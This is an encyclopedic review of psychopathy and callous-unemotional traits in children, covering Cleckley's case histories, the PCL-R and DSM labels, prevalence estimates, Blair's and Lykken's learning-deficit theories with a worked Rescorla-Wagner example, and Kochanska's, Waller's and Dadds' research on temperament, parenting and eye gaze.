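# Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits as a failure to acquire moral values despite an ordinary upbringing

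## What psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits are

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of shallow emotion, lack of guilt and empathy, manipulation and, on most measures, antisocial conduct. Psychologists call the emotional core of this pattern (low empathy, low guilt and shallow feeling) callous-unemotional (CU) traits when it appears in a child or adolescent. People with these traits are usually neither stupid nor deluded. They can say what the rules are and often what another person is feeling. Some were raised by parents who taught much the same lessons to their other children, and those children turned out ordinary. Researchers still disagree about why the lessons did not work for the children with these traits.

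The modern idea of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, a psychiatrist in Georgia who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Doctors before him had used the word "psychopathic" for almost anything, including addiction, mood disorders and intellectual disability. Cleckley wanted to reserve it for a narrower group of patients who fit no existing diagnosis. The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"* puts them at about an eighth of his patients. They talked pleasantly, reasoned well and showed little anxiety, but they had histories of theft, fraud, drunkenness and abandoned jobs. One of them, a boxer and veteran named Max, modelled religious figures out of chewed bread and presented them to the hospital staff. His talent earned him paints, then a private room to work in, and then his release, after which he promptly got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

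Many of the families of Cleckley's patients were respectable, and a few were prominent. *A Possible Environmental Pattern to Develop Psychopathy* (Abe, 2015) lists what Cleckley recorded about their home lives. Joe's father was a leading man in one of Alabama's largest cities. Jack had a brother who was vice-president of a bank, another who did well in business and two sisters who were comfortably off, and all of them tried to help him. Roberta stole small things from shops and from her own home, and her parents consulted the pastor, the school superintendent and all her teachers. Milt's mother came to feel that the meaning of her words did not affect him. Cleckley could find no consistent cause in these upbringings. Abe thinks the cause was parents who cared about success and kept an emotional distance that outsiders could not see. This is speculative, because it rests on scraps of family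 history with no comparison group, and Jack's successful brothers and sisters presumably had the same parents.

The encyclopedia entry *Psychopathic Personality*, which follows Cleckley closely, gives a longer portrait of a patient in her early twenties. She showed high intelligence in tests and in her work, though she worked only some of the time. She had stolen and lied since early childhood, and punishment made no difference, yet she was almost never defiant. When her parents caught her in a lie, she usually agreed that she had done wrong. At eighteen she left home, apparently on a whim, and disappeared for two weeks. When she returned, she showed no remorse about her parents' anxiety. Her family went to considerable trouble and expense to let her try nursing, secretarial work and a government job. She made a good impression at each, then stopped turning up or ran off. After several stays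 in hospital, she wrote her psychiatrist a glowing letter thanking him for her new life. She promptly relapsed, but kept giving his name to employers as someone who would vouch for her high moral standards.

This woman doesn't seem to have lacked any information. She knew what her parents wanted and what the rules were, and could say so with feeling. The mother of another of Cleckley's patients said of her daughter's promises to stop that "she doesn't mean it enough to matter." The young woman also gained little from her behavior. She stole things she had no use for and threw away jobs she was good at, which a cold, shrewd egoist would have kept. Cleckley thought this aimlessness typical, which means that his patients were poorly guided by their own long-term interests as well as by other people's. Later descriptions of psychopathy often put more weight on calculated exploitation, so they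 only partly match Cleckley's.

### The adult measure

Cleckley relied on 16 criteria and his own clinical judgement. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, turned the idea into a scored checklist, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, according to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021). Some researchers use 25 to mark a milder, "subclinical" level.

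*Psychopathic Traits in Adult versus Adolescent Males* (2024) sorts what the checklist measures into four facets. The interpersonal facet covers grandiosity, glibness, lying and manipulation. The affective facet, which is closest to CU traits, covers a lack of remorse and empathy, shallow feeling, and a refusal to accept responsibility. The lifestyle facet covers impulsive and reckless living, and the antisocial facet covers misconduct that starts early and takes many forms. Because the item scores are added together, two people can reach 30 with rather different combinations of traits.

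Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and some of its items (juvenile delinquency, revoked parole, variety of offences) suit prisoners best. Cleckley had put less emphasis on crime. It was common among his patients, but serious violence was not, and he insisted that a criminal record did not make someone a psychopath. This difference matters when the "psychopaths" in a study are convicts with high checklist scores. *Psychopathic Personality Traits Scale (PPTS)*, which tested a newer questionnaire on American prisoners, opens by acknowledging that the field still has no single definition of psychopathy.

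Psychopathy is also not an official diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) instead lists antisocial personality disorder, a broader category based largely on conduct. *Psychopathy and the DSM* (Crego and Widiger, 2014) traces the uneasy relation between the two through every edition of the manual. Popular writers often miss the distinction. For example, the often-repeated claim that one in 25 Americans is a sociopath comes from research on antisocial personality disorder, according to The New Republic.

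### The traits in children

CU traits are only one strand of what researchers measure when they look for psychopathy in the young, and a child can have them without the others. Herpers, Rommelse and colleagues (2012), in *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct*, counted at least 17 instruments and found that a model with three strands fitted the data best: sensation seeking, an arrogant and deceitful manner, and callous-unemotional traits. *Proposed Specifiers for Conduct Disorder-Short Version (PSCD-SV)*, a study of a newer questionnaire, likewise argues for measuring all the strands in childhood.

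The most common instrument for measuring callous-unemotional traits alone is the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits. It has 24 items in three groups (callous, uncaring and unemotional), and the child, a parent or a teacher can fill it in. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth* (Squillaci and Benoit, 2021) describes the scoring of each item, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "definitely true". One item asks whether the child feels bad or guilty after doing something wrong, and another asks whether the child is concerned about the feelings of others. Both are scored in reverse, so a firm yes lowers the total.

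Clinicians have a shorter route. In 2013 the fifth edition of the DSM added a label, "with limited prosocial emotions", that a clinician can attach to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, the manual's term for persistent and serious rule-breaking or aggression in the young. Herpers and colleagues set out the proposal behind it, whose four signs survived into the final manual:

- lack of remorse or guilt, not counting regret at getting caught;
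- a callous lack of empathy;
- unconcern about doing badly at school, at work or in other important activities;
- shallow or deficient emotion, including feelings that the child seems to turn on and off, or displays to get something.

The child must show at least two of these for twelve months or more, in more than one relationship or setting, and the clinician should ask people who have known the child for a long time. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, has a label of the same name. Clinicians can add it to a diagnosis of ICD-11's version of conduct disorder or of oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of defiance and temper that need not seriously harm anyone.

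The label cannot be given on its own in either system. A child who is cold but breaks no important rules gets no diagnosis, and many children are like this. In one community survey that Herpers and colleagues tabulate, 2 percent of children had conduct disorder, and a little under half of those also had high CU traits. A further 2.9 percent had high CU traits without conduct disorder. So about three quarters of the high-CU children in that survey did not have the diagnosis the label requires. Conduct problems without CU traits are also common, and the two should be kept distinct because conduct problems concern behavior and CU traits concern feelings.

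### How common psychopathy is

Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimated that 4.5 percent had psychopathy, but the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent, and the figure depends heavily on which measure the researchers used. For comparison, they cite figures for North American prisoners from the checklist's manual and a meta-analysis of homicide offenders.

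| Group | Measure | Share counted as psychopathic |
|---|---|---|
| General adult population | All measures together | 4.5% (margin 1.6–7.9%) |
| General adult population | PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% (margin 0–3.7%) |
| General adult population | Other measures, mostly self-report | 5.4% (margin 1.9–9.5%) |
| Male prisoners | PCL-R, 30 or more | 15.7% |
| Female prisoners | PCL-R, 30 or more | 10.3% |
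| Homicide offenders | PCL-R, 30 or more | 27.8% |

Differences between the questionnaires may not fully explain the gap between 1.2 and 5.4 percent. Rates were higher among students and company employees than in community samples, and once Sanz-García and colleagues allowed for the kind of sample, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. The choice of cut-off also affects the rate. Several of the studies counted anyone who scored above 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, this rule picks out roughly 2 percent of the group used to set the scale, whatever that group is like. Most of the evidence that Sanz-García and colleagues review suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. If it is, the number of psychopaths depends on where researchers set the cut-off, just as the number of tall people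 depends on what height counts as tall.

### From childhood to adulthood

High CU traits in a child are not the same as psychopathy. The traits are fairly stable over a few years. *Stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in at-risk adolescents* cites a North American study of 1,216 adolescents, recruited after a first arrest, whose CU traits were moderately stable over three years but declined at older ages. Fewer studies have followed participants into adulthood. Herpers and colleagues, who searched the literature up to the end of 2011, found no study of whether CU traits predict adult personality disorder.

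In 2007, Donald Lynam and colleagues published the best-known test of whether psychopathic traits as a whole persist from early adolescence into adulthood. Mothers had rated boys in Pittsburgh at age 13, and interviewers rated more than 250 of the same people at 24 with a short version of Hare's checklist. The two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.3. This is a real link, given the eleven-year gap and the change of both rater and instrument, but it leaves around nine tenths of the variation in the adult scores unaccounted for.

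Prevalence figures also suggest that most children with high CU traits do not become psychopathic adults. The community survey above found high CU traits in 3.8 percent of children, and the checklist measures find psychopathy in about 1.2 percent of adults. Even if every psychopathic adult had once been a high-CU child, only about a third of those children could have become psychopathic. This estimate is rough, because the margin of error for the adult figure extends to 3.7 percent, and at that rate nearly all of them could have. But *Psychopathy and Pride*, a study of fearlessness and social behaviour, points out that many high-CU children do not even develop conduct disorder. Findings about children with CU traits are therefore evidence about a risk and about how the emotional side of psychopathy might arise, rather than about future psychopaths as such.

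### Predicting, knowing and being moved

Suppose a six-year-old girl wants a toy that a smaller boy is holding. She may be able to predict that he will cry if she grabs it, and she may know that grabbing is against the rules and be able to explain the rule to someone else. She may also mind, in the sense that his crying or the grabbing itself is unpleasant enough to her that she leaves the toy alone. But a child can predict the crying and explain the rule without minding at all.

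Value learning, in the sense that matters for psychopathy, means coming to want or avoid things for their own sake through experience and teaching. A girl who has come to hate seeing a boy cry has acquired a value, while a girl who only hates being scolded has learned what adults will scold her for. Both will behave well as long as a scolding is likely, so their behavior looks the same when an adult is in the room.

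Psychopathy also differs from learning bad values. The 1952 edition of the DSM, which *Psychopathic Personality* quotes, had a separate category for people who had lived all their lives in what it called an abnormal moral environment. They might be criminals, but they could be strongly loyal to their own group and its code, so they had learned to care about something. The manual's "antisocial" patient, whom psychiatrists informally called a psychopath, had no real loyalty to any person, group or code.

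Some evidence suggests that predicting, knowing and being moved can occur separately. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood*, a study of temperament and parental warmth, treats moral thinking and moral emotion as separate components of conscience, alongside self-control and responsiveness to teaching. Herpers and colleagues report that boys with conduct problems and high CU traits had impaired affective empathy (another person's feeling did not affect them much) but intact cognitive empathy (they could work out what the feeling was), while boys with autism showed the reverse. The split may not be so clean in every child, since Squillaci and Benoit list poor recognition of emotions among the features of CU traits. Clinicians have traditionally held that psychopathic people know right from wrong, though "knowing" here may mean only that they can state a rule and apply it. Whether someone can fully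 understand a moral rule that never moves them is a philosophical question.

Researchers disagree about why some children understand other people's reactions and moral rules much better than they care about them. One view is that most children have an inborn response that makes other people's distress unpleasant to them, but that in these children it is weak or absent, so ordinary teaching has little to build on. Another is that these children could acquire the usual values, but that ordinary discipline works through fear and so suits a fearless child badly. A third group doubts that psychopathy is a single condition, and so doubts that it has a single explanation.

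## The view that an inborn response to others is missing

Parents can change what a child wants only by using things she already likes or dislikes. A scolding works if disapproval hurts, and taking away a treat works if she wanted the treat. Similarly, telling a six-year-old that a boy is crying because she took his toy changes what she wants only if his crying bothers her. Parents can build new dislikes from old ones, so that a child who hates scoldings comes to dislike whatever brings them on, but the first of these dislikes must be one that nobody taught her.

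This is probably the best argument for thinking that psychopathic people lack an inborn response. It would explain how a girl could get the same lessons as her brothers, understand them equally well and remain unmoved. But it shows only that moral teaching needs some inborn reaction to work on, not which one. David Lykken, an American psychologist, thought the missing reaction was fear. James Blair, a British psychologist, thought at first that it was a reaction to other people's distress.

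### Too little fear

In an experiment Lykken published in 1957, psychopathic people were slow to become afraid of a signal that came before something unpleasant. According to his low-fear hypothesis, most children behave partly because, after a few punishments, the thought of doing something forbidden frightens them. A child born with very little fear gets the same punishments but doesn't come to fear the thought. The psychologist Patrick Sylvers gives a similar account in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Fear Deficit a Harbinger of Future Psychopaths?*, and adds that such a child may keep tormenting a classmate whose frightened look would make most children stop.

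Lykken did not think fearlessness was bad in itself. The textbook chapter *Antisocial personality* quotes his remark that "the hero and the psychopath are twigs from the same branch". He speculated that how parents raise a fearless child determines which of the two the child becomes.

The hypothesis fits several of Cleckley's observations, such as his patients' lack of anxiety and indifference to punishment. It explains their lack of guilt less well, because fearing punishment is not the same as caring about the victim. In *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, Blair and Morton (1995) complained that psychopathy researchers kept assuming, without evidence, that punishment makes children moral. The evidence Blair and Morton knew of favored drawing the child's attention to the victim, and much of this happens with teachers and other children rather than parents.

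In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair explains why a smack is a poor moral lesson even for a child who fears it. It usually comes some time after the offence, and only when an adult willing to hit is around. A learner comes to fear whatever best predicts the pain, and in a home with a lot of smacking this is the parent. The child ends up afraid of her father but no more reluctant to hit her brother. Her brother's crying, by contrast, comes right after the blow and nearly every time, whether or not an adult is watching.

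### The violence inhibition mechanism

Blair's first model, from the 1990s, made the victim's distress the teacher. He proposed that people have an inborn "violence inhibition mechanism", which Levy, in *The Psychopath*, a 2005 review of a later book by Blair and two colleagues, describes as common to many mammals. Blair, Marsh and colleagues, in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality* (2006), set out how it was supposed to work. Applied to the girl who grabs a toy, the steps are:

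1. The boy looks sad or frightened. His expression sets off a reaction in the girl: her body becomes aroused, her attention goes to him, and the part of her brainstem that responds to threats becomes active, which usually makes an animal or person freeze. She finds this unpleasant.
2. The idea of grabbing is still in her mind when this happens, so her brain links the two.
3. After enough such episodes, the thought of grabbing sets off the unpleasant reaction by itself, before anyone has cried.

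By the last step, the act itself has become unpleasant. *Simulating murder*, a study of why people are averse to harmful acts, contrasts this with the more familiar idea that people avoid punching someone because they think about the pain it would cause. Someone trained in the way Blair describes would hesitate even without thinking about the pain.

The girl also doesn't need to work out what the boy is thinking, because seeing his face is enough. This lets the model explain how a person could have cognitive empathy without moral concern, or moral concern without much cognitive empathy. Blair and Morton report that psychopaths did well on complex tests of reading other people's minds but showed no bodily arousal at signs of distress. Blair and colleagues point out that autistic children, who often have difficulty reading minds, still distinguish between harming someone and breaking a convention,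 such as not talking in class. Most children say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking would then be fine. Blair predicted that psychopaths would have trouble with this distinction, and his early studies found that they did.

### Why Blair replaced it

The violence inhibition mechanism responds only to other people's distress, but psychopathic people also react weakly when there is no victim. They show less bodily arousal than other prisoners while waiting for an electric shock, and they tend to keep playing a card game after it has stopped paying. Levy says that Blair and his colleagues gave up the model because it could not explain findings like these, which other researchers had collected to support rival theories.

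The philosopher Shaun Nichols had raised a different problem, which was that Blair's mechanism could explain why people find certain events bad but not why they judge only some of them to be wrong. An earthquake causes distress, so the thought of one should become very unpleasant, yet nobody thinks that an earthquake has done something morally wrong.

Blair's replacement, the integrated emotion systems model, treats distress as one unpleasant event among many. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, links actions and objects with the pleasant or unpleasant events that accompany them, such as pain, a loud noise, or another child's crying or delight. An area at the front of the brain, the medial orbital frontal cortex, then uses the resulting expectations to choose between actions. Psychopathic people form the unpleasant links poorly, so they learn little from either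 a victim's tears or a threatened shock. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* points to the amygdala because it takes part in all the processes that seem to be impaired. Blair and colleagues answer Nichols's earthquake example by saying that people call a harmful event wrong when they also see an intention behind it. They must then say that a drunk driver intended an outcome he could have expected, which stretches the meaning of "intended".

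The new model covers more, but it also predicts impairments that psychopathic people don't have. The amygdala helps with several things they do well, including learning about rewards and judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Blair and his co-authors therefore suggested that only some of its functions are affected, perhaps through the brain chemistry of stress. In passages from their book reproduced in *Notes on Psychopathy*, they also say they assume a genetic cause. Each change is reasonable, but the model is hard to refute if it exempts whatever psychopathic people turn out to be good at. Levy thought the picture "somewhat messy" and said that Blair and his co-authors admitted this.

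### Slow learning and weak reactions

According to Blair, the learning could go wrong in at least three ways. The unpleasant event may send a weaker signal to the amygdala, the cells there may respond less to the same signal, or they may be worse at forming links however strongly they respond. He doubted that researchers could soon tell these apart, and thought their effects would be similar. In a simple model of learning, the effects are similar at first but become very different later.

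Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a standard rule for this kind of learning in 1972. In simplified form, it is

change in V = a(L − V)

Here V is how unpleasant the girl finds the thought of grabbing, L is how unpleasant she finds the boy's crying, and a is her learning rate. V starts at 0 and becomes negative as she learns. Each time she grabs a toy and he cries, V moves a fraction a of the remaining distance towards L. Suppose that a is 0.2 and L is −1 for a typical child. V is then −0.2 after one episode, −0.36 after two, and about −0.49 after three.

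A slow learner finds the crying as unpleasant as a typical child does but has a learning rate of only 0.02. Cells that form links poorly would cause this. A child with a weak reaction learns at the normal rate, but the crying bothers her only a fifth as much, so L is −0.2. Weak signals or unresponsive cells would cause the weak reaction. The numbers are illustrative.

| Child | a | L | V after 10 episodes | V after 20 | V after 200 |
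|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.2 | −1 | −0.89 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.02 | −1 | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.98 |
| Weak reaction | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Suppose that having the toy is worth +0.5 to each child, and that a child grabs it whenever this outweighs V. The typical child stops after four episodes and the slow learner after 35. The child with the weak reaction never stops. After 200 episodes she is no closer to stopping than she was after 20, and another thousand would make no difference. After ten episodes, though, she and the slow learner are both still grabbing the toy, so an observer could not tell which of them would benefit from more teaching.

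Her parents could add a scolding, so that grabbing turns out as badly for her as for the typical child. This works while they are in the room. If she then grabs a few toys when nobody is there to scold her, V drifts back towards −0.2, and after about five of these the toy's appeal outweighs it again. She has to grab unsupervised to discover that no scolding follows, and some children won't. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about human social instincts, argues more generally that people unlearn a learned desire unless inborn rewards keep backing it up.

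The example depends on the assumption that L is fixed. If affection or practice could make a child mind other people's crying more, upbringing could help the child with the weak reaction a great deal. The arithmetic can't show whether this is possible.

A weak reaction also doesn't make a child cruel. If a toy is worth only +0.1 to her, she leaves it alone. *Notes on Psychopathy* reproduces a passage from the book by Blair and his colleagues that applies similar reasoning to crime. An ordinary person who is short of money rules out robbery because the idea repels him, while a psychopathic person in the same position may consider it. A richer or cleverer psychopath may be just as cold but have easier ways to get what he wants. This can explain crimes committed for gain, but not why one of Cleckley's patients stole things she had no use for, because a weak reaction matters only when a person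 has a motive for the act. Byrnes guesses that some psychopathic people are chronically under-aroused and do harmful things for the stimulation, which would supply the motive.

### Whether anything is broken

The slow learner expects grabbing to feel much better than it does, and she takes dozens of episodes to correct this. The child with the weak reaction learned as fast as the typical child, and she correctly expects the boy's crying to be slightly unpleasant for her.

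Byrnes objects to the word "deficit." In a comment on an online essay about psychopathy, he pointed out that nobody would say he had a deficit in enjoying scary movies because most people like them and he doesn't. Everyone's brain could have something like a dial for this, with his at an unusual setting. Psychopathic people may likewise find certain things much less unpleasant than others do, without any malfunction. He was also wary of laboratory games in which psychopathic people lose more points than others. They may care about things other than points, and they might do better in a game that rewarded indifference to losses.

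*Social drives 1* gives the theory behind this. Byrnes thinks people have social drives, which are inborn reactions that make other people's feelings or approval rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. One, which he calls "Sympathy Reward", makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see a friend suffer, and its strength varies from person to person. A strong drive doesn't guarantee kindness, because someone who can't bear to see suffering can look away instead of helping. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, he says he generally prefers to explain differences in adult personality by the strength of such drives rather than by childhood, mostly because of research on heritability.

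His objection is a good one if the problem is a weak reaction, but a very low learning rate would be a deficit in the ordinary sense. Some of the evidence from adults also looks like a fault. Blair describes psychopathic adults who were slow to change a choice that had suddenly gone from always winning to always losing, and others who had trouble stopping an action on a signal, a task that has little to do with feelings. But Blair allows that drug use might have caused some of this, and children with psychopathic tendencies coped normally with the sudden switch. For children, then, a low setting is at least as plausible as damage. This affects what treatment should aim for, since there may be no fault to repair.

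### What the view predicts

If the missing response is inherited, identical twins should be more alike in CU traits than fraternal twins, and growing up in the same home should add little to the resemblance. Identical twins need not match perfectly, however. *Antisocial personality* mentions a small study with several identical pairs in which only one twin had an antisocial diagnosis. Genes therefore can't be the whole cause of the diagnosis, though it depends heavily on conduct. Twin studies also can't show which response is missing, because fearfulness and sensitivity to distress could both be inherited.

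Conditioning experiments could help test these explanations. If Lykken's account or Blair's later one is right, psychopathic people should be poor at learning to fear any signal that something unpleasant is coming, including a noise or a shock. If only the violence inhibition mechanism is impaired, they should have trouble only when the unpleasant thing is another person's distress. Long experiments would be more informative than short ones, because slow learners should eventually catch up, while people with weak reactions should level off early.

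If this view is right, discipline should have less effect on these children, whether it involves punishment or gentle explanations of the victim's feelings. In a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues, which Blair cites as support, parenting that appeals to empathy was associated with less antisocial behavior in most children, but not in those with the emotional features of psychopathy. The result could also mean that these children needed a different kind of parenting. There would be stronger evidence against the view if some way of raising them made other people's distress bother them more, and the change lasted when nobody was rewarding or scolding them.

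Finally, if this view is right, psychopathic people should be able to work out what others feel but be little affected by it, even when they try to be. If they could react to someone's pain with ordinary emotion because an experimenter asked them to, the response would not be missing, and the question would be why they so seldom respond that way.

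## The view that the upbringing does not fit the child

Ordinary discipline might fail even with a child who is able to acquire a conscience. Scoldings and gentle explanations both rely on making a child uneasy about what she has done, so a child who is hard to make uneasy will learn less from them than her siblings do. On this view, she has everything that morality requires, but her parents' ordinary methods do not suit her, and different ones might have worked.

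This view fits Cleckley's respectable families well. Parents who had already raised two well-behaved children had good reason to raise the third the same way. But the view needs evidence that another method of upbringing exists and that it produces a real conscience.

### Two routes to a conscience

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has done the most to supply this evidence. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, explain her reasoning. A toddler who frightens easily feels some discomfort when her mother quietly tells her off. The discomfort makes her pay attention but is mild enough that she can still take in what her mother is saying. Because nobody forced her to behave, she comes to think of behaving well as her own choice. The next time she is tempted, the discomfort returns and she holds back.

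The same quiet words barely affect a fearless toddler. Her mother could become harsher until the girl reacts, but by then the girl is likely to be angry and resentful, and less willing to accept the rule. Kochanska therefore proposed that fearless children acquire a conscience through a "mutually responsive orientation", a relationship in which parent and child respond readily to each other and enjoy each other's company. A child in such a relationship tends to cooperate eagerly with her mother and gradually adopts her mother's rules, with fear of punishment playing little part.

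Kochanska and Aksan report a test of part of this process. When mother and child had a more responsive relationship in the first two years, the child enjoyed their time together more in the third year and followed rules better at about age five. This held after the researchers controlled for the child's earlier enjoyment and conduct.

The researchers measure guilt by staging an accident. An experimenter shows the child an object she has rigged to fall apart, explains that it is special to her and gets the child to promise to be careful. When it breaks, she expresses mild regret and waits a minute, and observers later score whether the child looked away, tensed up, confessed or apologized. She then brings in an intact copy and reassures the child. To measure conduct, the researchers leave the child alone with attractive toys that the mother has forbidden, or with a game that the child can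 win only by cheating. A child who has only learned to avoid scoldings has little reason to behave in either situation.

### How well the findings hold up

Kochanska (1997), in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, studied 103 children aged two and three, then saw 99 of them again at four and 90 at five. Fearful toddlers whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience at four. Among fearless toddlers, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted a stronger conscience at both four and five. The evidence that temperament made a difference was weaker at five. Kochanska and Aksan report a similar split when researchers measured changes in children's skin conductance in response to emotional stimuli instead of watching for fearful behavior.

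Two further studies, reported in Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, gave more mixed results. One followed 106 children with their mothers, and the other followed 102 children with both parents. In both studies, a good relationship with the mother predicted better outcomes for fearless children, which in the second study included following rules without supervision. A good relationship with the father had no such effect. The pattern appeared only when the researchers measured temperament and parenting in the child's second year.

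The timing may be meaningful, or the findings may just be inconsistent. Kochanska (2026), in *An impressive state‐of‐the‐science account and an exciting springboard for new paths*, argues that the first two years matter because the relationship between parent and child forms before parents start giving many orders. A child who already trusts her parents is inclined to cooperate, while one who doesn't may take the same order as hostile. On this account, warmth builds trust in a way that avoiding harshness alone does not.

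Her laboratory later studied 200 families with children born in 2017 and 2018. The researchers measured how much odd masks frightened the children at 16 months, rated their relationships with their parents at three, and watched for rule-breaking at four and a half. Fearfulness alone was not clearly related to rule-breaking. But among relatively fearless children, a one-point improvement in the relationship with the mother went with about 0.4 points less rule-breaking, on scales where a point is roughly a standard deviation. Fearless children with poor relationships broke more rules than fearful ones, while those with good relationships broke fewer, so the second route seemed to work at least as well as the first. Again, the researchers found nothing similar for fathers.

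Most of these children were well behaved and had fairly gentle parents, so the results may not extend to children with severe problems. The results are also correlational, and most come from one laboratory. A Spanish study, *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood*, supports them only in part. Warmer parenting at ages three to six predicted a stronger conscience a year later, which in turn predicted fewer psychopathic traits, but this held regardless of how fearless the child was. The study also reports a marginal tendency for warmth to matter more for less fearless children. It presents this as consistent with earlier work, but taken literally it is the opposite of what Kochanska predicts.

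The link between warmth and CU traits is better established than the claim that fearless children especially need warmth. *Parenting Characteristics and Callous-Unemotional Traits in Children Aged 0–6 Years* (Chau, Eapen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies and found strong evidence that the traits are related to both warm and harsh parenting, although individual findings conflicted. *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion* describes one study in which parents' low positive regard and low sensitivity towards an infant predicted callous behavior at ages two and a half and five.

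### When affection means little

A fearless child can follow Kochanska's second route only if she enjoys being close to her parents. In 2019 the psychologists Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner proposed, in their Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model, that children with CU traits often don't enjoy it much. In this model, a child who is insensitive to threat learns little from punishment, danger, or other people's anger and distress, and a child who finds little reward in affiliation (close, friendly contact with others) has less reason to seek people out or care how they feel.

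Boston University's questionnaire for parents, *STARS parent report 1* (2024), illustrates the two parts. For one, it asks whether a child needs comforting during thunderstorms and can tell from a parent's tone of voice that the parent is upset. For the other, affiliation, it asks whether she talks about feelings with the parent and likes to be picked up and swung around.

Low affiliation could explain why a child is cold, whereas low fear doesn't, since a bold child may be very affectionate. Low affiliation would also explain why having both traits should be especially risky. A fearless child can still learn through attachment to her parents if she is affectionate, and an aloof child can still learn through mild discomfort if she is timid, but a child who is both fearless and aloof can't learn in either way.

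Some evidence suggests that fearlessness alone does not lead to callous-unemotional (CU) traits. *A Unique Path to Callous-Unemotional Traits for Children who are Temperamentally Fearless* (Goffin, Boldt and colleagues, 2017) followed children in 102 families from age 2 to 12, and describes a path to CU traits for those who were both fearless and unconcerned about their own transgressions.

Waller and Wagner later took part in a demanding test of their model. Broussard, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning*, studied 978 children from poor rural areas of North Carolina and Pennsylvania. They had 39 measures of temperament, taken between the ages of six months and four years, and caregivers' ratings of CU traits at seven. They trained a statistical model on three quarters of the children and used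 it to predict the traits in the rest. Its predictions explained only 2 percent of the variation in those children's traits. Four of the ten most useful predictors concerned affiliation, mostly how cheerful the child was, and none concerned fear. In a separate analysis, affiliation was weakly and negatively related to CU traits (standardized coefficient −0.14) but unrelated to symptoms of conduct disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

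Broussard and colleagues point out that their measures were crude. Many were single ratings by visitors to the home, and a child who hung back from a visitor could have been aloof or shy. The fear measures involved scary masks and unfamiliar things, not punishment or an angry face. The study also left out parenting. If Kochanska is right that a fearless child can turn out well or badly depending on the child's relationship with the parents, fearlessness should predict little when researchers ignore that relationship. Even so, the result counts against the idea that low fear by itself makes children callous.

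The model also doesn't cover every child with CU traits. *Heightened Emotional Sensitivity* notes that some of them are anxious and unusually sensitive to threat.

### Looking at the eyes

A child might also be unmoved by someone's fear because she doesn't notice it. Researchers found that patients with damage to the amygdala were bad at recognizing fearful faces because they paid too little attention to the eyes, and that they improved when told to look there. This led Mark Dadds, an Australian psychologist, to suspect that something similar happens in children with CU traits.

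Dadds and his colleagues showed schoolboys in Sydney photographs of adult faces for two seconds each and asked them to pick the expression from a list of six. Among 33 boys aged 8 to 15, those with higher CU scores were worse at recognizing fear, with a correlation of −0.52. Among another 65 boys, the correlation was −0.36 when they could look wherever they liked. It almost disappeared (0.05) when the researchers told them to look at the eyes, and returned (−0.24) when they told them to look at the mouth. The mouth instruction came last, so practice can't explain the improvement with the eye instruction.

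Eye tracking supported this explanation. *Reduced eye gaze explains "fear blindness" in childhood psychopathic traits* (2008) found that boys with high psychopathic traits looked less at the eyes but no differently at the mouth. Among these boys, those who more often looked at the eyes first were better at recognizing fear (correlation 0.50).

A failure to look could have a large effect on moral learning. Suppose the typical girl in the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.2, grabs toys from a boy who looks hurt but makes no sound. If she sees his face only one time in five, grabbing seems to have no bad result the other four times. V, which measures how unpleasant she finds the thought of grabbing, would hover around −0.2 instead of approaching −1, about where it ended up for the child with the weak reaction. But if someone got the girl to look every time, about three more episodes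 would make grabbing unpleasant enough to outweigh the toy. Prompting the child with the weak reaction to look wouldn't help, because she already sees the boy's face and doesn't much mind it.

Dadds thinks the trouble starts early. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* explains his argument that eye contact arouses a child and engages the parts of her brain involved in thinking about people, so a child who misses it may fall further and further behind in empathy. He and his colleagues therefore observed children who had oppositional defiant disorder with their mothers. The children with high CU traits returned less affection than the others and made little eye contact. The amount of eye contact was unrelated to how coercive the mother was or how she felt about the child, but it was related to psychopathic fearlessness in the father. This suggests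 that the mothers hadn't caused the problem, and it hints at inheritance.

Later studies have not always found that children with CU traits avoid the eyes. *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?* calls the recent results inconclusive. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* describes a clinical study of 73 young people aged 11 to 16 in which those with high CU traits showed no significant deficit in automatically shifting their gaze to fearful eyes. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* covers research mostly on offenders, in which three of five studies linked higher overall psychopathy scores to looking less at the eyes.

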